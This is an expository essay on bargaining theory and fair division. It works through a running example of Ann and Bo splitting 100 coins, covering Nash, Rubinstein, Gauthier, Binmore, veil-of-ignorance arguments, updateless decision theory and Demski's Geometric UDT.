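Parties that stand to gain from different rules will not easily agree on a rule. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by modelling the bargaining itself. If we specify who can make an offer, when, and what happens after a refusal, self-interest might determine the division without anyone first accepting a standard of fairness. Some philosophers have gone further and tried to derive justice from self-interest.

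Nash derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation in which each person acts alone. Theorists now use "Nash programme" to mean the search for games whose equilibria match an axiomatic solution. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, regard the two approaches as complementary. They add that the theory predicts what rational bargainers will do and has little bearing on what a just agreement would be.

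### The demand game

The game of secret claims is a version of the demand game that Nash published in 1953. Every split of the 100 coins is an equilibrium, so the game alone doesn't predict anyone's share. Nash solved this by making the bargainers slightly unsure of what is feasible. Suppose Ann and Bo know only that the pile holds about 100 coins. Claims that total 99 always succeed, claims that total 101 always fail, and the chance of success falls smoothly in between.

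1. If Ann is claiming *x* coins, one more coin would raise her utility by a fraction of about 1/*x*.
2. If Bo is claiming *y* coins, one more would raise his by about 1/(2*y*), because a square root grows half as fast in percentage terms.
3. Each raises the claim until the percentage gain in utility only just makes up for the percentage fall in the chance of success.
4. That fall depends only on the total, so it is the same for both. Therefore 1/*x* = 1/(2*y*), and Ann claims twice as much as Bo.
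5. As the uncertainty shrinks, the total approaches 100, so Ann gets 66.7 coins and Bo 33.3.

This is the Nash solution, and the two of them reach it without accepting any of his axioms. (They could still both claim far too much and get nothing. Nash's result covers only equilibria with some chance of agreement.)

Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics but did not see why it was relevant, since Ann and Bo might know exactly how many coins there are. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, object more specifically that Nash builds in symmetry by having the uncertainty affect both bargainers equally. If the same excess looks twice as risky to Ann as to Bo, the condition in step 4 becomes 1/*x* = 2/(2*y*), and they claim 50 coins each. Duman and Trockel prove that different weightings of the risk can select any efficient split that gives both bargainers something.

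This objection has less force against agents with a shared procedure. Copies of one program with the same evidence about the pile will assign the same probabilities, whereas two people may judge a risk differently for no good reason. The copies still need some initial uncertainty about the pile.

### Offers and counter-offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model replaces the single pair of claims with alternating offers. One player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the player who refused makes a proposal in the next round. This can continue forever, but both players are impatient. A coin in the next round is worth only δ₁ of a coin now to the first player, and δ₂ to the second, where both numbers are between 0 and 1.

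Nash equilibrium allows too many outcomes here, because a player could demand 80% and vow to refuse anything less. Rubinstein therefore looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. This rules out a vow to refuse an offer unless refusing it would be in the player's interest.

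Suppose both players value coins linearly. Let *x* be the first player's share when she makes the offer, and *y* the second player's share when he does.

1. The second player can refuse, wait a round and get *y*, which is worth δ₂*y* to him now. The first player offers him exactly that, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*.
2. By the same reasoning, when he makes the offer he gives her what waiting is worth to her, so 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.
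3. Together these give *x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in it the players agree immediately. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, the first player gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. If the second player makes the opening offer instead, the first player's share drops to 64%. Even if both players have a δ of 0.9, whoever makes the opening offer gets 52.6%.

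The advantage of making the first offer disappears as the rounds get shorter, because refusing an offer then causes almost no delay. Patience still helps, and with the same two rates of impatience and very short rounds, the more patient player gets about 68%, whoever makes the first offer.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky later replaced impatience with risk. The players no longer mind waiting, but every refusal carries some chance that the talks will end with nothing for anyone. This version applies directly to Ann and Bo:

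| Chance that a refusal ends the talks | Ann's coins if she makes the first offer | Ann's coins if Bo makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.7 | 42.9 |
| 10% | 70.1 | 63.1 |
| 1% | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Close to 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Both columns approach the Nash solution, which is the split with the largest product of utilities. With a 10% risk, Ann values Bo's offer 0.9 times as much as her own, and Bo values Ann's offer 0.9 times as much as his own. The product of their utilities is therefore the same under either offer. One offer gives Ann more than the Nash solution and the other gives her less, so both must approach it as the risk falls.

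This seems to be the strongest result of the Nash programme. Ann can gain from Bo's dislike of risk because he has more to fear from a breakdown, and the model shows exactly how much she gains. But the model assumes that both face the same risk, take turns and never commit to a position.

### How much the protocol decides

Small changes to those rules can alter the result drastically. Suppose each round of delay costs a fixed number of coins instead of a percentage. If it costs the first player 1 coin and the second player 2, Binmore and colleagues report that the first player gets all 100. If the costs are swapped, the first player gets 1.

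In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The advantage then shifts to the player who moves second. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players play another game in each period they disagree, and its outcome determines their payoffs for that period. If the players are patient enough, there can again be many equilibria, some with wasteful delays.

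Even the original model gives a single answer only under favourable conditions. If the players must divide a dollar in whole cents, and each values money in the next round at more than 99% of money now, every division is an equilibrium. If three players take turns proposing and must all agree, every division is an equilibrium as long as each values money in the next round at least half as much as money now.

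The model also gives us reason to doubt our earlier split between the employer and the worker. They could make $20 and $10 alone and $100 together, so splitting the gain equally gave them $55 and $45. Suppose each can earn her separate income only by leaving the negotiation for good. If they are equally patient and the rounds are short, they get about $50 each, because neither would leave a deal worth $50 for $20 or $10. The worker would get $50 even if she could earn nothing alone. What someone could earn alone changes the split only if it is more than she would get from the deal. An employer who could make $60 alone, for example, would get $60. The two would get $55 and $45 only if they kept earning their separate incomes while they negotiated.

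Other protocols lead to other solutions. In one by Hervé Moulin, each player names a probability, and whoever names the higher one makes the first offer. If the second player refuses, he can propose any division, but it takes effect only with the probability that the first player named. To avoid a refusal, the first player must offer him at least that fraction of the most he could get. Competition to go first raises the fraction until both players get the same fraction of their maximum, so Ann and Bo end up with the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of 61.8 and 38.2. Binmore and colleagues mention the natural criticism that auctioning the right to dictate is hardly bargaining as we normally understand it.

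In his 2020 survey, Serrano lists protocols that lead to nearly all the main solutions of cooperative game theory, including the Shapley value and the core. This variety makes an arbiter harder to avoid, because Ann would favour one protocol and Bo another, for the same reasons that they favoured different axioms. When people bargain, custom or circumstance often supplies the protocol, but a designer who writes a shared procedure for Ann and Bo has to choose one.

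### The offer most likely to succeed

The product in Nash's formula has a simpler interpretation that doesn't require a protocol. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, imagine a mediator who can propose one division but can't impose it. Each bargainer has a private threshold and accepts any division that meets it. If the mediator thinks the thresholds are independent, the chance that both bargainers accept is the product of their separate chances of accepting. She wants both to accept, so she should propose the division that maximizes this product.

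Suppose she believes that each agent's chance of accepting an offer equals its utility as a fraction of that agent's maximum. Ann would then accept 50 coins half the time, and Bo would accept 25 half the time. The best proposal depends on how the mediator thinks the thresholds are related:

| The mediator's belief about the thresholds | Ann's coins | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| High and low thresholds coincide as much as possible | 61.8 | 62% |
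| Independent | 66.7 | 38% |
| One is high when the other is low, as much as possible | 75 | 25% |

These are the Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and relative utilitarian splits from earlier. (The match in the first row is partly luck, since Bastianello and LiCalzi show that no belief of this kind reproduces the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in every problem.) The three rules now correspond to different beliefs about the facts, and the mediator could use evidence to learn which belief is right.

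Two diplomats who share the same estimates of what their governments will accept, for example, could use the same reasoning without a mediator. But this reasoning doesn't help Ann and Bo much, because each can read the other's program. The thresholds are therefore not hidden, and the shared procedure would have to determine what they should be.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt to derive morality from self-interest. Gauthier starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a straightforward maximiser takes the other player's choice as given and defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided the terms are roughly fair, and otherwise defects. Gauthier argues that people have a self-interested reason to become constrained maximisers.

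People can't read each other's source code, but Gauthier thinks they can judge each other's dispositions better than chance. Take the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 4 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, he exploits her with probability *q*. In every other case both players defect. The average payoffs are:

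- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3*rq*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats when *p* is more than twice *q*. If only a tenth are, *p* must be more than six times *q*. A few constrained maximisers among many cheats therefore need to be very good at telling each other from cheats.

Critics have accepted that having the disposition can benefit an agent but denied that acting on it is rational. Derek Parfit describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make his behaviour under its influence rational. Peter Danielson argued in *Artificial Morality* (1992) that constrained maximisers are also too generous, because they cooperate even with people who cooperate unconditionally. An agent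 that exploits such people does better, just as PrudentBot does better than FairBot.

Gauthier's agent requires fair terms and refuses lopsided deals because accepting them would invite others to offer them. But an agent could equally be disposed to refuse any share below 70%, and if others can detect this, the same argument supports that disposition. Gauthier therefore needs a separate theory of which terms are fair.

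### Concessions and baselines

Under Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession, each person first claims the largest gain they could get from a deal without leaving anyone else worse off than with no deal. A person's relative concession is the fraction of that gain they give up, and the principle selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

If Ann gets 75 coins, she concedes 25% of her possible gain. Bo's utility is then 5 instead of 10, so he concedes 50%. If Ann gets 61.8 coins, both concede 38.2%, and any other split would require a larger concession from one of them. For two people, the principle always gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

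Gauthier argued that we can't expect a rational person to make a concession that we wouldn't be willing to make in their place. This is close to Harsanyi's defence of symmetry and has the same weakness. It also doesn't explain why we should measure concessions from a claim that nobody expects to succeed. In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen had instead measured concessions from the bargainers' current proposals. Suppose Ann proposes 80 coins for herself, and Bo proposes 50 each. Ann would lose 37.5% of the utility she is asking for by giving in, while Bo would lose only 36.8%, so on Zeuthen's principle Bo should give way. As Binmore and colleagues explain, this principle leads to the Nash solution. Gauthier's and Zeuthen's ways of comparing concessions are both plausible, but they give Ann different numbers of coins.

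Gauthier also needs a starting point from which to measure gains. Nash's 1953 theory lets the bargainers create one with threats. Suppose two people can divide 100 coins, which they value linearly, and both get nothing without a deal. Now suppose the first acquires a weapon that can make the second lose 30 coins, at the price of losing 10 herself, and she can commit to using it if talks fail. An agreement now produces 100 coins and avoids 40 in losses, for a total gain of 140. Splitting this equally makes each person 70 better off than if talks failed, so the first ends up with 60 coins and the second with 40. The first gets 10 more coins than she would have without the threat, even though she never carries it out.

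Gauthier rules this out. He measures gains from a baseline in which nobody has improved their own position by making others worse off, a condition he adapted from John Locke's theory of property. With that baseline, the weapon makes no difference and the two get 50 coins each. He defends this baseline by arguing that agreements made under coercion don't last. If masters free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise once the coercion ends.

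That works only if the whips are actually given up. The first bargainer still has her weapon after the agreement, and Gauthier hasn't shown why someone who cares only about her own coins should bargain as if she were unarmed. The baseline looks more like a system of rights than a result of self-interest, and much of the outcome's fairness comes from it.

Gauthier came to doubt parts of the theory. In a 1993 essay, *Uniting Separate Persons*, he replaced minimax relative concession with Nash's solution. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that a rational agent should keep a promise that has benefited her but should not carry out a threat that has failed, because the failed threat has left her worse off than if she had never made it. By *Twenty-Five On* (2013), he no longer treated the problem as one of bargaining between maximisers. He now thought that rational cooperators aim directly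 at a Pareto-optimal outcome and choose the one in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. For two people, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule again. It may be a better account of cooperation, but it no longer derives fairness from agents who each maximise only their own utility.

### Norms that enforce themselves

Ken Binmore, one of the economists behind the work on alternating offers, rejects Gauthier's first step. In his two-volume *Game Theory and the Social Contract* and in *Natural Justice* (2005), he argues that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. He calls the argument that like-minded players should cooperate "the fallacy of the twins". He thinks people cooperate because they meet repeatedly. For example, a hunter has reason to share meat today because he can expect some tomorrow only if he does.

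Repeated games have many equilibria, and Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved as a way to choose among them, because groups that could agree quickly on an efficient equilibrium did better than groups that fought over it. Such a norm needs no police or inner sense of duty, since following it is each person's best reply when the others do. He models the norm as a bargain behind a veil of ignorance, in which people imagine that they might turn out to be either party.

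The norm requires a rate of exchange to compare one person's gain with another's, and Binmore argues that cultural evolution supplies it. Suppose that people in Ann and Bo's society regard one unit of Bo's utility as equivalent to 11.5 of Ann's, and call a division fair if it gives the two equivalent gains. Under this norm, Ann gets 66.7 of 100 coins, the same as in the Nash solution. Binmore argues that if a situation stays the same for long enough, the rate will adjust until the norm and the Nash solution give the same division.

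The norm affects the split when circumstances change faster than the rate does. If the pile suddenly doubles to 200 coins, the old rate gives Ann about 110 and Bo 90, whereas a new Nash bargain would give her 133 and him 67. Bo can appeal to fairness and get 23 more coins than his bargaining position alone would bring. Over time, the rate would rise to about 16 and he would lose those extra coins.

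Binmore's account explains how selfish agents can care about fairness without an outside enforcer. It doesn't show that the norms deserve respect, and Binmore doesn't claim that it does. A rate of exchange that reflects past bargaining power will favour whoever was powerful. History can also select an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants play the same game every day. On one island, people expect friendliness and get 50 each, while on the other they expect aggression and get 20 each. Anyone on the second island who tries being friendly alone gets nothing.

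### Conventions learned from experience

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf gives history an even larger role. In *Strategic Justice* (2019), he defends the view, which goes back to David Hume, that justice is a system of conventions that benefits everyone who follows it. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018), he criticises theories that derive the division from rationality alone, because they require bargainers to know too much about each other. In his model, bargainers start with some expectations, observe what others do, update those expectations, and choose a best reply. He shows that they can learn many different conventions for the same bargaining problem.

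For example, suppose two players who value coins linearly play the game of secret claims and can each claim only 20, 50 or 80. In the first player's past games, seven in ten opponents claimed 20 and the rest claimed 80, so she expects an average of 56 coins from claiming 80 and 35 from claiming 50. Nine in ten of the second player's opponents claimed 80, so his best choice is 20. She gets 80 coins and he gets 20, which confirms what both expected. If both had mostly met people who claimed 50, they would have settled on equal shares just as firmly.

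Laboratory evidence suggests that experience affects bargaining. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, players with unequal discount factors tended to adjust their opening proposals based on the previous agreement. The researchers could explain the size of the adjustments only by also allowing for a tendency to refuse unfair offers.

Over a very long time, learning may favour one convention. H. Peyton Young showed this in 1993 with a model in which people usually make the best reply to a sample of past bargains but occasionally make mistakes. Suppose a large population of Anns and another of Bos have a convention of 50 coins each. A Bo who gives up one coin loses about 1% of his utility, so he will settle for 49 once slightly more than 1% of the Anns demand 51. An Ann would lose 2%, so she will settle for 49 only if about twice that share of the Bos demand 51. Mistakes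 will therefore tend to shift the convention in Ann's favour, until giving up a coin would reduce both sides' utility by the same percentage. This happens when Ann gets 66.7 coins and Bo gets 33.3, which is again the Nash solution.

Different kinds of mistakes can lead to a different convention. Serrano contrasts Young's result with a 2018 paper by Hwang and colleagues, in which people are more likely to depart from a convention when they have done badly under it, and these departures are to some extent deliberate. The convention that lasts longest is then the egalitarian one, which gives both sides equal gains in utility. With Ann and Bo's current utilities, Ann would get 9.5 coins under that rule. If we multiplied Bo's utilities by 10, she would get 61.8.

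Ann and Bo have no common past, but their shared procedure could simulate one. It could run thousands of imaginary bargains between agents like them and adopt whatever convention emerged. Both would compute the same history, so their claims would be compatible. Somebody would still have to choose the simulated agents' initial expectations and the kind of mistakes they make, and Ann's share could range from 9.5 coins to 66.7 or more depending on that choice.

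## Choosing before one knows one's position

A simulated history needs someone to set its starting point. Ann and Bo's designer could more simply have the program choose a division before it learns whose utility function it will receive. Ann and Bo favour different procedures because each knows their own position. An agent that doesn't yet know its position has an interest in both, so it might choose impartially without caring about anyone else.

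A policy says what to do in every situation an agent might face. In updateless choice, the agent picks the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation, and then keeps to it. Wei Dai proposed this idea in 2009 as updateless decision theory (UDT).

The usual example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks you for $100. On heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After you see tails, paying just costs you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. *another attempt to explain udt*, an informal explanation, sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Your decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and learning which one you are in doesn't change the policy.

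### The 100 coins from behind a veil

Suppose an agent has even odds of becoming Ann or Bo. If its policy gives Ann *x* coins, its expected utility is ½*x* + ½√(100 − *x*). This is half of Ann and Bo's total utility, so maximizing it has the same weakness as maximizing the total. Bo gets a quarter of a coin with the current numbers, but rescaling his utility can give him any number of coins up to 100.

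Neither Ann's preferences nor Bo's determine whether the agent would rather be Ann with 50 coins or Bo with 50. The agent therefore can't calculate an expected utility across both positions until someone fixes an exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bo's.

The difficulty disappears if both positions come with the same tastes. Suppose the employer and the worker, who can make $100 together, each have utility equal to the square root of their dollars. An agent that might become either would give them $50 each. Splitting their gain equally gave the employer $55, because she could earn more alone. Behind the veil, that advantage doesn't affect the division as long as both get at least what they could earn alone, so the result is closer to an impartial judgment than to a bargain. But if both value money linearly, every division of the $100 is worth $50 on average, and the agent has no reason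 to prefer one.

The odds matter as well as the scale. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, points out that setting the odds and setting the scale are separate problems, which look like one because only the product of the two affects the choice. If we multiply Bo's utilities by 10 and give the agent a two-thirds chance of becoming Bo, Bo gets all 100 coins, just as he does with even odds and a multiplier of 20.

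### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, a condition that Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gives his choosers no probabilities and argues that they would make the worst position as good as possible.

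Here is what each method does with the coins if we apply both to utility:

| Bo's utilities multiplied by | Ann's coins with the best average | Ann's coins with the best worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 75 | 61.8 |
| 11.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 14.1 | 50 | 73.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 82.8 |

A larger multiplier makes Bo's coins count for more in the average, so maximizing the average gives him more of them. Maximizing the worst case gives him fewer, because he needs fewer coins to keep up with Ann. Garrabrant illustrates the two extremes with characters from *Sesame Street*. Maximizing the average gives almost everything to Cookie Monster, who gets enormous utility from each cookie. Maximizing the worst case gives almost everything to Oscar the Grouch, because hardly anything pleases him.

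The worst case also depends on where each utility function has its zero. If we add 50 to all of Bo's original utilities, Ann's share rises from 9.5 coins to 56.6. The average method still gives her 99.75, since adding a constant doesn't affect which split has the highest average.

Rawls avoided these comparisons by measuring positions in primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. If coins are the measure, the worst position is as good as it can be when Ann and Bo get 50 each, which is the equal-money rule again. Harsanyi thought we could compare utilities by imagining ourselves with another person's tastes and circumstances. Perhaps people can do this, since they are psychologically similar, but a program whose only inputs are two rankings of gambles has no basis for the comparison.

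### Where the two veils agree

The two columns of the table meet at Nash's solution, 66.7 coins for Ann. Garrabrant shows that this is no accident. Given the odds of being each person and a zero point for each utility function, some scale makes both veils recommend the same outcome. With even odds, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take the outcome with the largest product of gains, and scale the utilities so that everyone gets 1 there.
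2. As in the earlier argument for Nash's rule, no outcome can then have an average above 1.
3. Nobody can then get more than 1 unless somebody else gets less than 1. So 1 is also the best possible worst case.

If we also require everyone to end up with the same utility, no other outcome has this property. Garrabrant explains in a comment that without this requirement, there can be many such outcomes when three or more people are involved. When the odds of being each person are unequal, he raises each person's gain to the power of the probability of being that person, then multiplies the results.

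Garrabrant describes his post as "mostly propaganda" for Nash's solution. It is still useful to an agent that is drawn to both veils and has no way to compare utilities. But the scale comes from the options available, so it doesn't measure how good it is to be Ann compared with being Bo. Like Binmore's rate of exchange, the multiplier that makes the veils agree rises to about 16 if the pile doubles, even though neither person's tastes have changed.

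### There is no veil

The main objection, made in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), is that nobody is actually behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who didn't know he was going to be king would agree that kings shouldn't oppress people, but an actual king knows that he is king. Rich people know that they won't need the charity they are asked to support.

Ann is in the same position as the king. Suppose she and Bo somehow agree on a scale under which they would choose 50 coins each behind the veil. If she could get 66.7 by bargaining, she may accept that she would have chosen 50 without knowing her position and still ask why that should matter to her now that she knows it.

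A defender of updateless reasoning can reply that this question also arises in counterfactual mugging. An agent that pays after the coin lands tails loses $100 and gets nothing in return. It pays because paying was the better policy before the toss, and agents with that policy earn more on average. Someone who accepts this reasoning about the coin toss can't dismiss the veil merely because Ann now knows her position.

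The strength of this reply depends on what the agent could have preferred before it knew its position. Suppose a designer writes a program, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give it Ann's utility function or Bo's. Before the toss, the program could have ended up with either. But it had no utility function of its own yet, so the designer had to decide how to weigh the two outcomes.

Now suppose that Ann has never thought there was any chance of her being Bo. Then her best policy in advance is the one that gets Ann the most coins.

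Updateless decision theory avoids part of this problem by giving the agent a single utility function over whole histories of the world, which stays the same whatever the agent observes. Selfish preferences don't fit this easily, because "as many coins as possible for me" refers to Ann's coins when Ann has the preference and to Bo's when Bo has it. A selfish agent might have been glad to commit before learning whether it was Ann or Bo, but if it never did, it can reply that it has no commitment to keep.

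### Armstrong's missing rule

Stuart Armstrong, who designed the agents that look for improvements, encountered the same problem in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), which studies agents that don't know which of several copies they are. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

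Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to tails. Armstrong asks instead what she should pay. If the price is *x* and all her awakenings serve one cause, a policy of buying earns 2(1 − *x*) on tails and loses *x* on heads. The average of the two is 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, buying is worth 0.5 − *x*, and her limit is 50p. The right price therefore depends on how she weighs her copies' interests against each other.

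Selfish copies can be identical and still want different outcomes. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". This conflict does little harm with the coupon, because copies that can't tell themselves apart can't on average gain at each other's expense.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents that aren't identical using what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how the agents' decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because two players who believe it both cooperate, whereas two players who believe "we will choose differently" both defect, which makes their belief false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its own expected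 utility.

Ann and Bo have too many linkings to choose from. If both believe that she will claim 70 coins and he will claim 30, they will make those claims, and the same is true of 50 each. Armstrong acknowledges that when agents' positions differ, they may disagree about who should get most of the gains, and the decision becomes a negotiation. His theory is therefore incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide gains. He assumes that one exists and doesn't specify it, since the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't require it.

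### Cooperation with distant agents

Some agents have to settle on a division without being able to negotiate. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017 that people should cooperate with agents elsewhere in the universe, so far away that neither side can affect the other. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents who reason much as we do but have other goals. If we decide to give their goals some weight, that is evidence that they are giving some weight to ours. The argument is Hofstadter's, applied to agents with different values, and its supporters call it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

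Each agent must work out the same compromise alone. Oesterheld suggested putting everyone's utility function on a common scale, for example by making each one vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then maximising the sum. Treutlein examined this proposal in the model of distant agents from our discussion of coalitions.

His first result supports part of it. Each agent can choose its own weights for everyone's utility, but agents who choose different weights generally waste some of the gains. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either person's goal. Alice's utility is the total amount spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so an agent who spends *r* units on it adds √(2*r*) to his utility. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

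Suppose Alice and Bob both decide to compromise, but Alice treats one unit of Bob's utility as worth one of hers, while Bob treats it as worth 2.5 of hers. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3.125, so she gets 11.375 and he gets 3.5. If each had spent about 1.81 on Bob's goal instead, she would have got the same amount and he would have got 3.81. Treutlein proves that when the agents' options vary smoothly, they can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities.

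He doesn't think a scaling method should determine the weights, because the resulting compromise can leave someone worse off than no compromise. In his example, the first agent can sacrifice 1 unit to give the second agent 3, and the second has nothing useful to offer in return. Both utility functions vary equally across the outcomes, so Oesterheld's method adds them with equal weight, which requires the first agent to make the sacrifice.

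Someone with even odds of being either agent would accept this arrangement, which is worth 1 on average, but the first agent knows its position and has no reason to accept. Treutlein extends the point to updateless agents, who also start with some beliefs about what a compromise will bring them and must expect to gain from it. The updateless reply to the king is therefore limited, because he will accept the veil only if his starting beliefs gave him a real chance of being someone else.

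### The Nash solution as a meeting point

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. He suggests the Nash solution, which leaves everyone better off than the fallback. Under it, Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

He favors Nash's rule partly because he thinks distant agents are likely to think of it. It is simple to state, and both axioms and models of bargaining support it. He reports that searches for papers linking it to non-cooperative bargaining found more than ten times as many as similar searches for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, though he admits that Nash's fame and head start may explain the difference. He also objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats agents who share a goal. If three agents divide one unit of gain and two of them have the same goal, that rule gives their goal half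 a unit, while Nash's rule gives it two thirds.

These are reasonable grounds for guessing what others will do, but they are the kind Schelling described, and a civilisation with a different history of mathematics might find another rule more obvious. Treutlein says that the step from "I chose this rule" to "they will choose it too" rests on psychological plausibility, not on a theorem. Part of the difficulty is that each agent is trying to work out what its choice implies about the others while they do the same about it, so it can't settle those beliefs before choosing.

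The agents must also agree on the fallback. If everyone pursues only their own goals, the fallback is a Nash equilibrium, but Nash's theory of threats gives a different fallback. In one of Treutlein's examples, a player gets 2.5 when threats are used, compared with 3 in the game's equilibrium. He doubts that threats should matter much between agents who can't communicate, but considers the choice of fallback an open problem.

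How much agents gain depends on how common they think other values are. In one of his models, two value systems are equally common overall, but each agent may expect its own to be more common among the other agents. If an agent thinks half of the others share its values, the Nash solution gives it 41% more than it would get if everyone pursued only their own goals. The gain drops to about 5% if it thinks three quarters do, and to less than 1% if it thinks nine tenths do. The gain falls more slowly if each goal has more sharply diminishing returns.

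### Equilibria that allow for evidence

A Nash equilibrium can't represent this kind of cooperation, because it holds the other players' choices fixed when one player's choice changes. Treutlein instead uses the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. This is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which any action a player might take has the highest expected utility for that player, given what taking it implies about the others' actions.

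In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players think they will almost certainly both cooperate, with a tiny chance that they will both defect. Given that I cooperate, I expect 3, and given that I defect, I expect 1, so I cooperate. As the tiny chance shrinks to zero, we get a dependency equilibrium in which both players certainly cooperate. (The tiny chance is there because we can't say what defecting would imply if its probability were exactly zero.)

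Spohn proved a folk theorem for two-player games, and Treutlein extended it to many players who are uncertain about each other and have a continuous range of options. Under the theorem, any definite plan that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. For this to hold, each player only needs to believe that if they deviated from the plan, the others would play the Nash equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if the fallback is a Nash equilibrium.

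All the other splits of Ann and Bo's coins are also dependency equilibria, since none is worse for either of them than the equilibrium in which both claim 100 in the game of secret claims. Suppose Ann believes that Bo claims 30 if she claims 70, and 100 if she claims anything else. She should then claim 70. Similar beliefs would support 50 and 50, or even 10 and 10 with 80 coins wasted. The result resembles the folk theorem for programs, except that a belief about correlation replaces a threat in the source code. Treutlein accepts that dependency equilibria alone do little to narrow down what the agents should believe.

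### Bargaining inside one agent

Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, proposed in 2025 to build the bargain into the updateless agent. He was thinking of an AI system that has to learn what humans value. Suppose it starts with even odds that they value rainbows or puppies, and will soon find out which. It can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90.

If only what happens in the actual world counts, the best policy is to find out and then make the right thing. But values can also extend to worlds that might have existed. A lover of rainbows might care about how many there would have been if humans had valued puppies. Demski calls such values nosy neighbours. The table shows the average value of each policy:

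| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, an updateless agent always makes rainbows because they are slightly easier to make. It ignores everything it learns about humans, which is a disaster if humans value puppies.

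Demski's alternative, Geometric UDT, treats the possible values as parties to a bargain:

1. Divide the agent's initial beliefs into hypotheses, each with its own utility function.
2. As the fallback, take the policy of an ordinary agent that updates on what it observes.
3. Choose the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback, allowing no hypothesis to lose. (Without that condition, two losses would multiply to a positive number.)

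In the example, the fallback is to make whatever humans turn out to value. No policy can improve on it for one hypothesis without making things worse for the other, so each hypothesis still gets what the fallback provides, and the agent no longer makes rainbows when humans value something else.

Ann and Bo's designer could do the same with the hypotheses "I am Ann" and "I am Bo", using no deal as the fallback. Ann would then get 66.7 coins whatever scale we use for Bo's utility, which solves the scaling problem behind the veil. But the agent would no longer maximise its own expected utility. With the original numbers and an even chance of being Ann or Bo, this split gives it an expected utility of 36.2, compared with 50.1 for the split that gives Bo a quarter of a coin.

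Garrabrant's argument shows that the agent's choice has the highest average under some other set of weights. Here, the agent acts as if it had a 92% chance of becoming Bo. Demski calls these weights a "fair prior" and recommends it over the agent's honest prior, because an agent using the honest one can completely ignore a hypothesis even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. That is a good reason for a designer who wants to protect every hypothesis, but a purely selfish agent behind the veil might not want that. Demski adds that he chose Nash's rule mostly out of habit and that other bargaining rules could replace it.

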